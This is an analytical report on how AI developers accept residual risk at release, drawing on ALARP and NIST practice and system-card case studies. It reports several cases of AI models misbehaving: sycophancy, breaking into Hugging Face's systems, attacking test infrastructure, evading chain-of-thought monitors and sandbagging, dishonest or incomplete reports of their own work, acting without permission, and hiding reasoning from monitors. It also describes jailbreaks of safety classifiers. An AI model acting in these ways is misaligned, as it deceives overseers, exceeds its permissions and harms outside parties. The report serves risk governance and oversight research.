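# Accepting residual risk in AI releases: who decides, by what threshold, and how the accepted risks add up

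## What it means to accept a remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards, the measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Risk acceptance is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead with a stated residual risk. Engineers and regulators developed both ideas for nuclear plants, chemical works and government computer systems. The ideas matter for artificial intelligence because companies release general-purpose models with faults they know about and cannot fully remove. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The models were in commercial use, so their developers were running some risk of misuse, whether or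 not anyone had recorded a decision to accept it.

### Kinds of risk

*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff of Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of that harm. A hazard is something that could do damage. Water on a staircase is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people use the stairs and how badly a fall would hurt them. A model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is also a hazard, and the risk depends on who asks, what else they would need, and how many people an outbreak would reach.

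The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk broadly in its general standard, ISO 31000, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Under the broader definition, a late product launch is also a risk, and a manager may weigh it against an injury on the same scale.

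Inherent risk is a system's risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Risk can also be described as absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is the whole risk a system poses, regardless of what other systems exist, while marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the usual way to calculate marginal risk, which is to estimate how often a harm would occur without language models, using historical rates and incident reports, then estimate how often it would occur with them, and take the difference. If criminals would carry out 100 crippling ransomware attacks a year without AI and 130 with it, the marginal risk is 30 attacks a year.

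Marginal risk is a useful measure for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. It is much less useful for harms that AI would create, such as a system escaping human control, because there is no existing risk to compare against. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that analysts should express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The choice of baseline is also unsettled. It could be the world without current AI systems or the world with them, and the second could include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. The same model might add 30 attacks a year compared with a world without AI, and almost none compared with a world where a rival already sells something equally capable, so a figure for marginal risk means little without a stated baseline.

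### From planning to a decision

Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard risk management process, adapted from ISO 31000, in five stages. In planning, the organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria, including how much risk it will accept. In identification, it finds the hazards, the events that could trigger them and their consequences, and commonly lists them in a risk register. In analysis, it estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with the criteria set in planning. If a risk doesn't meet the criteria, the organisation moves to mitigation, where it adds safeguards and then assesses the risk again. This repeats until the risk meets the criteria, or until the developer halts the release or withdraws a model already on the market.

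Guide 51 also ranks the safeguards, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because a guard can fail and people may not follow instructions. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are keeping dangerous material out of the training data, filtering the model's outputs, and publishing a usage policy.

It matters most that the acceptance criteria come first, because a company that writes them after seeing the test results can choose criteria that the model passes. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to specifying acceptance criteria and using them to decide whether to proceed, but practice is looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable"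 level and finds them vague and discretionary, with no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The reviewers fairly object that the company will operate with some tolerance for risk in any case, so it could state its current tolerance.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Evaluating a risk can have more than two outcomes. British regulators sort risks into three bands, which *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes for the nuclear industry. Risks in the top band are intolerable, and ONR calls them unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, so low that the regulator will usually check the operator's claims and spend its effort elsewhere. An operator may run risks in the middle band only after reducing them until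 they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Most nuclear activities fall in this middle band.

ONR writes that "tolerability does not mean acceptability." Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible. ONR uses "accepting" more strictly, to mean being content with the risk as it stands. By that definition, much of the risk that AI companies accept at release is only tolerable.

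The test in the middle band comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a safeguard only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1m to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, and spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Between these extremes, the test favours safety. Suppose a safeguard costs £5m and the harm it would prevent is valued at £1m. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator would leave it out. Under ALARP, the operator must still install it unless five to one counts as grossly disproportionate. ONR has no fixed formula for this, but it starts from evidence given to the Sizewell B power station inquiry, which suggested a factor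 of ten for high risks.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its now-withdrawn advice on major chemical hazards, sums up the exercise in two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? Under the second question, an operator who wants to stop reducing the risks must explain why. An operator can answer both well and still have an accident, because ALARP does not mean zero risk. HSE is now reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

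This approach carries over to AI only in part. HSE inspectors usually judge ALARP by established good practice, but a new technology may have none, so they compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Deliberate misuse is a more serious problem. ONR does not apply the bands to nuclear security, because numerical estimates are unreliable when an intelligent adversary plans its actions. It instead makes a qualitative judgement about threats, targets and consequences. Much of the catastrophic risk from AI, such as help with biological weapons, also involves such an adversary, so the bands are better suited to accidents than to misuse.

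### What acceptance is not

ISO Guide 73 defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and SNIA's dictionary for the data-storage industry repeats that wording in its *risk acceptance* entry. A good deal of what is called acceptance does not meet this definition. Accepted risks are still subject to monitoring and review.

Accepting a risk requires knowing about it. CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, counts "a yet unknown cyber-attack" among the residual risks of its computer systems. That is reasonable, because the danger remains after every safeguard is in place, but nobody can make an informed decision about an attack that nobody has thought of. A developer can leave a safety margin between its estimate of the risk and its limit. The EU code calls for a margin to cover, among other things, the possibility that tests failed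 to draw out everything a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out.

CMS lists four responses to a risk: avoid it, mitigate it, transfer it or accept it. Insurance, outsourcing and contracts all transfer risk, meaning that someone else pays for the harm. They do not make the harm less likely, so Ziosi and colleagues do not count transfer, or acceptance, as mitigation. Passing a risk to a customer can be done properly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how in its 2018 guidance for federal computer systems, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. An agency that wants to use an outside cloud service reviews the provider's evidence, may ask for more safeguards, and then has its own official sign an acceptance. A person who clicks through a chatbot's terms of use does nothing comparable,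 and the victim of a fraud that the chatbot helped to write has not agreed to any terms at all.

An organization can also tolerate a risk by default, when staff know of a flaw but the product ships or stays in service without anyone with authority ever comparing the risk with a criterion. To outsiders, this can look the same as acceptance.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how developers argue that their models are safe, gives a hypothetical example of genuine risk acceptance. A developer trains its model on human ratings of its answers to stop it helping with weapons. Some harmful answers still get through, so the developer adds a second method, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it replies. But the first method also makes the model more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear. The "risk owner", the person who answers for the risk,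 may then spend more on reducing the sycophancy or accept it. A list of hazards drawn up at the start could easily miss this risk because one of the safeguards created it.

### What a complete record holds

US government practice provides most of what a form for accepting risk needs. A NIST authorisation contains the decision, its terms and conditions, a termination date or review schedule, and any events that would trigger an earlier review. IRS's *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, a template memo from the US tax authority, opens with a statement accepting the residual risk and requires reports on known weaknesses at least quarterly. It expires after three years and must be signed by both the authorising official and the system's owner. At CMS, only the chief information officer may sign, and may not delegate the task.

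The memo gives the size of the risk only in an attached assessment and has no line for measures the official considered and rejected. A record for an AI release needs both in the main document. The table shows an example for Larkspur, an invented chatbot with a known flaw.

| Field | Entry for Larkspur |
|---|---|
| Risk | In long conversations Larkspur sometimes endorses a user's plan to stop a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. Harm runs from none to hospital admission or death. |
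| Estimate | 12 bad replies in 4,000 simulated conversations with safeguards on (0.3 percent); 60 in 4,000 with them off. At 200,000 such conversations a month: about 600 bad replies. |
| Uncertainty | Statistical range of 310 to 1,050 a month. Real users may press harder than simulated ones. Share who would act on the reply: a guess, 1 to 10 percent. |
| Criterion, set before testing | At most 1,000 bad replies a month, measured at the top of the range. |
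| Safeguards relied on | Training against flattery; a filter that spots talk of stopping medicine and adds advice to call a doctor. |
| Alternatives rejected | Six more weeks of training, which might halve the rate: would miss the launch date. Refusing all talk of medicines: users also ask about dangerous combinations. |
| Person responsible | The chief product officer, by name and signature. |
| Conditions | Release to half of users. Staff check 5,000 real conversations of this kind each month. Withdrawal if the rate passes 0.5 percent. |
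| Expiry | 90 days, or at once if the company changes the model, gives it a memory or connects it to a pharmacy. |

The release needs the first condition to meet the criterion. With all users included, the top of the range is 1,050 bad replies, which fails; with half of them, it is about 525. After the half release, roughly 2 to 50 people a month would act on the bad advice. As the uncertainty row shows, most of that range comes from the guess about users' behaviour, which no test of the model can narrow. The launch date is the weakest entry. Under the ALARP test, the company would have to show that a six-week delay is grossly disproportionate to halving the harm, and a reviewer can challenge this reason only because someone wrote it down.

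### Why the decision comes back

A CMS approval usually lasts three years, but a major change, which can include a software upgrade, ends it early. Few AI products would keep an approval for long on those terms, because leading developers release new models several times a year and change existing ones between releases. They train a model further, rewrite the instructions it receives before each conversation, or tighten or loosen a filter. Any of these changes can make an earlier risk estimate wrong, even if the product's name stays the same.

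NIST has a procedure called "ongoing authorization" for systems that change continually. Steady monitoring replaces periodic renewal, and the official acknowledges from time to time that the acceptance still holds. The procedure can begin only after a complete first review, done from scratch.

For AI, even the timing of that first review is uncertain, because use begins before release. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to do this than about public releases. Some researchers they cite suspect that companies largely lack internal rules for these decisions. If a company accepts the remaining risk only at public launch, exposure to that risk may already have lasted months.

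People keep finding new uses for a model after its release. What it can do depends on how they prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect it to, and outside companies retrain models for their own purposes. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Developers also test many safeguards on short exchanges, while some of the worst harms build up over months of use. A written record of the assumptions behind accepting a risk at least lets someone notice when one of them is no longer true.

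### Who bears the risk, and the missing total

A US official who authorises a federal system accepts, in NIST's wording, risk to "individuals, other organizations, and the Nation". The official therefore accepts risk on behalf of people who have no part in the decision, as does an AI developer releasing a model. Larkspur's maker collects the subscriptions, most users get a helpful assistant, and a few patients and their families bear the harm. For catastrophic risks, the harms and benefits are divided even more unequally. An engineered epidemic would reach people who had never used the model, while the revenue from it goes to the developer and its investors, though other benefits, such as faster medical research, could also reach many people. ONR's idea of tolerating a risk to secure certain benefits is simplest to apply when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefits. Partly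 for this reason, the nuclear regulator considers more than the risk to the most exposed individual and sets separate targets for accidents that could kill 100 or more people.

Another limit of the Larkspur record is that it covers only one flaw. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry, advises operators and regulators to judge the safety of the whole facility rather than its elements in isolation. The term for this in ISO's vocabulary is risk aggregation, and older industries have several methods for it. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' frameworks concentrate on accepting or rejecting individual risks, and that the criteria for the total risk are "often absent or left implicit".

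The gap is larger when several models are involved. The EU code's commitment concerns the risks "stemming from the model", one model at a time. Even in the British nuclear system, an operator's ALARP duty covers only the risks and costs of its own business, and ONR is responsible for weighing effects across several operators. A dozen AI companies could each sign twenty sound records of accepted risks without anyone adding up those risks. There is also no agreed rule for adding them up. Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear even whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

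## Known problems with which AI models have been released, delayed or withheld

Larkspur is invented, but developers publish enough about some real models to reconstruct similar decisions. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its abilities, tests and known problems. A system card is the developer's own account and usually appears on release day, after the company has made its decision.

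### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI traced the change partly to a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, the update had done well in standard tests, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive results, which it later described as "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it three days after the launch.

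Nobody had estimated how large the problem was, so OpenAI's decision to release the update was not the informed decision that ISO's definition of risk acceptance requires. The testers had only an impression, and OpenAI gave more weight to measurements of other things. It afterwards committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good. OpenAI could undo the update quickly because it runs the model on its own servers, but this did not help users who had already acted on bad advice.

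### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available, the first time it had done this. Its staff had begun using an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability that can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

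Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this restriction, and it judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic therefore made its most cautious release decision outside its formal criteria. The public benefited in this case, but a company can drop a restriction at its own discretion when no rule requires it.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share a *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with added classifiers, went to the public. The classifiers are programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5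 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 70.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview about equal. The public therefore received a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April, and the case for releasing it depended on the classifiers.

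Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect. It planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks at once. It summed up the evidence by calling the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

The evidence for that description is uneven. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrow successes, but the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 protected by similar defences, and they could not use highly automated methods. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. AISI staff tested the final launch version and got answers to single harmful questions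 within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one.

AISI warned that the time it needed does not measure the strength of the safeguards, because the testers had to adapt their methods. Even so, AISI's test is probably the most informative of these, and it was still running when Anthropic released the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards at length, later described a jailbreak of Fable that amounted to asking it to "fix this code" (Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*). Fixing code defensively involves much of the same work as attacking it, so a filter that blocks every such request would also block people repairing software.

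### Fable 5 and conversations about self-harm

The same system card reports a more ordinary flaw, which appeared when Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and counted how often the model behaved appropriately throughout.

| Model | Through the API, without added instructions | In Anthropic's claude.ai app |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
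| Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | not offered |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

Other companies use the API to build products on the model. The margins of error overlap, so these figures alone do not prove a decline. But Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found the new model slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Clinicians disagree about this advice. It was also more likely than Mythos Preview to give users a diagnosis they had not mentioned.

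Before launch, Anthropic rewrote the standing instructions that the model receives in claude.ai. The change made both faults less common, but it worked less well on replies that endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping, and Anthropic left that problem for the training of future models. It justified the release by saying that the new instructions had largely dealt with these issues in its own app.

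The same model therefore carries two levels of residual risk, depending on how a person accesses it. Anthropic encouraged API customers to add comparable safeguards, but this is much weaker than the customer's signed acceptance in the NIST procedure. The advice is on page 80 of a document of more than 300 pages, so a small company building a companionship app could easily miss it, leaving the app's users to bear the risk.

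### The delay of Astra

Flaws that look minor at release can be serious under other conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it disclosed that the model went beyond users' intent more often than its predecessor, sometimes taking actions nobody had asked for, but said that "absolute rates remain low". OpenAI first released the model in a limited preview for trusted partners, which it said the US government had requested.

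In a separate incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs. OpenAI had instructed the model to develop exploits and switched off its production safeguards, so the figure does not describe normal use, but it shows how much a "low" rate can depend on the tasks in the test.

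On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical capability threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, although Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview for much the same reason.

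The slowdown affected training as well as the launch date. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring system for internal work. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is one of few developers to publish the cost of a safeguard, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

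On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. During the delay OpenAI had added safeguards and gathered evidence about them until it judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, though Astra's abilities had not fallen. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in the test where Sol had tried in 56 percent of runs. It refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, as Fortune (2026) reported.

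The refusal rate is a large improvement over an earlier model's, but OpenAI's criterion concerns the absolute risk of severe harm. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past them at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals. The release depends on those layers, so their failure rates matter at least as much as the published one.

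OpenAI also released Astra with a flaw that affects one of these layers, the monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI went ahead because these results came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI had found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

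The second reason is weaker than it looks. Part of the evidence is a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags came from monitors that read the models' written reasoning, a model that wrote down less incriminating reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The infrastructure test is better evidence because it is based on what the model tried to do.

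The approved use then grew to include "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about them to the system card on 29 September, less than four weeks after the original release.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

By then OpenAI had also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026 and was better at completing long tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that the model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it acted without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay and quotes Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", while Zeff reports that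 OpenAI scrapped the release.

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). The comparison is useful but incomplete, because every brake design has some failure rate and regulators must decide how low it has to be. Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

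That missing figure became important on 17 November, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 was also easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response. Mowshowitz considers this a partial fix.

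OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because it was dishonest about its actions, and seven weeks later released GPT-6.2, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit problems from its reports. These decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.1's dishonesty may have been far more frequent or severe, and GPT-6.1 also tended to exceed its permission. To know whether GPT-6.2 was much better or OpenAI had changed its threshold, outsiders would need both models' rates on the same test and the threshold OpenAI applied.

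### Internal use of a withheld model

Companies can use a model internally while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced the model's restricted release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, it appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and employees use it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them, so its stated reason for withholding the model was routine research practice rather than danger.

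Anthropic made the disclosure in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the combined catastrophic risk from its models. Axios notes that in the same report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

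Using such a model internally is an acceptance of risk if someone with authority knowingly decides to do it. Anthropic came close to this with Mythos Preview. Worried about damage to its own systems, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, the first time it had done so, and opened access only after the model passed. A day is short for a model with those abilities, but the company at least separated the decision to use the model from the decision to sell it.

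The Hugging Face break-in shows that a test without adequate controls can harm an outside company that had no say in it, even when no customer is involved. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not monitored all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It appears to have tolerated a risk by default in the unmonitored runs.

Internal use removes some dangers, because anonymous criminals cannot query the model and the company can restrict who uses it or switch it off. The risk of misaligned action remains, and may be greater than in public use. OpenAI had regarded internal deployments and its most advanced training runs as its highest-risk work, because they can combine a powerful model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A company that withholds a model therefore needs a separate record of the risks of using it internally.

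*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the monitors. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted to keep the best models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

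An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

The article cites anonymous sources, gives no test results and doesn't specify how many employees it means by "many", so it is weak evidence about any particular model. However, its account of hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI published about Astra. Anthropic's reply weakens the case for keeping the strongest models in-house. Doing so would protect the public from misuse but wouldn't solve the containment problem. It could also reduce testing by outsiders, who found several of the weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards.

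### How widely models differ on one flaw

System cards make it hard to compare companies because each developer chooses its own tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models, for example, but it made that comparison itself. Models given the same test are easier to compare, and even two from the same company can differ widely. In OpenAI's infrastructure test, Sol often misbehaved and Astra never did.

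The gap suggests that much of this misbehaviour is avoidable with current methods, which matters for the ALARP question of what more a developer could do. The test covers only one flaw, though, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave worse in real work than its scores suggest. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

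### The cases compared

The companies run all of these models on their own servers, so they can withdraw them, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model for download. They can also change instructions and filters within days, but correcting a tendency learned in training often has to wait for the next model. None of these measures reverses harm that has already happened.

These cases cannot show how often developers delay models or how much risk the industry accepts. All of them come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may look worse than less open competitors because they disclose more. Undisclosed decisions are missing, including quietly cancelled models, warnings overruled before a launch, and internal uses that nobody reviewed. Companies also have more reason to publicise a cautious delay than a release that went ahead against staff advice, so the sample probably makes developers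 look more careful than they are.

| Model and decision | Type of flaw | What can be reversed | Stated justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, released April 2025 | Behaviour: testers' unease, later identified as sycophancy | The update, within days; not what users did on its advice | Good test results and users' approval |
| Mythos Preview, restricted April 2026 | Dangerous ability: finding and exploiting software flaws | Partners' access; not an exploit that has leaked | Wide access could speed up attacks, while limited access helps defenders |
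| Fable 5, released June 2026 | Behaviour: poor replies about self-harm | Instructions in Anthropic's app, within days; not injury or death | New instructions largely solve the problem in the app, with training to follow |
| Fable 5, same release | Safeguard: cyber filters that experts can partly break | The filters; not a completed attack | Breaking them is extremely difficult |
| GPT-5.6, released 2026 | Behaviour: exceeding the user's intent | Access; not every action taken, such as sending data out | Absolute rates are low |
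| GPT-6 Astra, delayed August and released September 2026 | Dangerous ability, and reasoning that is harder to monitor | Access and filters; the monitoring problem probably needs new training | Stronger safeguards, better behaviour than its predecessor |
| Model 2, internal use only, disclosed August 2026 | Uncertain ability and alignment | Internal access; not damage to outside systems | An exploratory model, never meant for release |
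| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld September 2026 | Behaviour: dishonest reports and exceeding permission | The decision itself, since OpenAI can still release it | It "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, released November 2026 | Behaviour: leaving obstacles out of reports | Access; not decisions that users based on the reports | Alignment similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, with stronger safeguards |

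## What level of risk counts as acceptable

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standard, which it did not publish. Developers do publish many of their criteria. They may name an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, set a pass mark on a test, require a convincing argument for safety, rate the risk in words such as "very low", or limit the probability of harm. Outsiders can check a test score fairly easily, but the score may have little to do with harm. A limit on the probability of harm addresses the risk directly, but nobody can yet estimate that probability well.

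### Abilities that call for stronger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A well-funded team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

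Another threshold covers models that have wide access to sensitive systems and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model reaches the last threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective overall, a doubled year makes it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

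Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Capability thresholds make such a promise more concrete, but they don't define the acceptable level, because capability is only one part of risk. The same model is far more dangerous in a free app than on an isolated computer. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't rule out a release. OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards when it released Astra, which had reached the Critical threshold.

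Meta's February 2025 framework came closer to measuring harm. Its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. This means comparing the model with other available tools, so an ability may stop counting once a competitor offers it.

A list of thresholds also covers only the dangers that its writers chose to include. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for offensive cyber ability, although that ability was the reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but finds the omission odd.

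The easiest threshold to check is the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using computing only as a first filter. A developer can forecast the amount before training begins, but it is a very imperfect guide to how dangerous the model will be.

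### Pass marks on tests

To apply a capability threshold, staff need something they can measure. xAI's framework of August 2025 set numerical limits. xAI would accept the risk of deploying a system that answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. For the risk of losing control of a model, it required a rate of lying below 50% on MASK, a test of honesty.

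xAI's limits have the advantage that anyone with the same tests can check the results. But a model that answers 4 percent of dangerous questions would pass the 5 percent limit, and an attacker can rephrase a question until the model answers it. xAI did not connect that limit to any expected number of attacks. The honesty limit is even harder to defend, since a model that lies in 49 percent of cases would meet it.

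Anthropic uses test scores as evidence and makes the decision by judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), its first periodic assessment under the new policy, describes a trial in which PhD-level experts used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic would treat an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per protocol as ruling out the dangerous ability, and the experts' protocols averaged 5.6.

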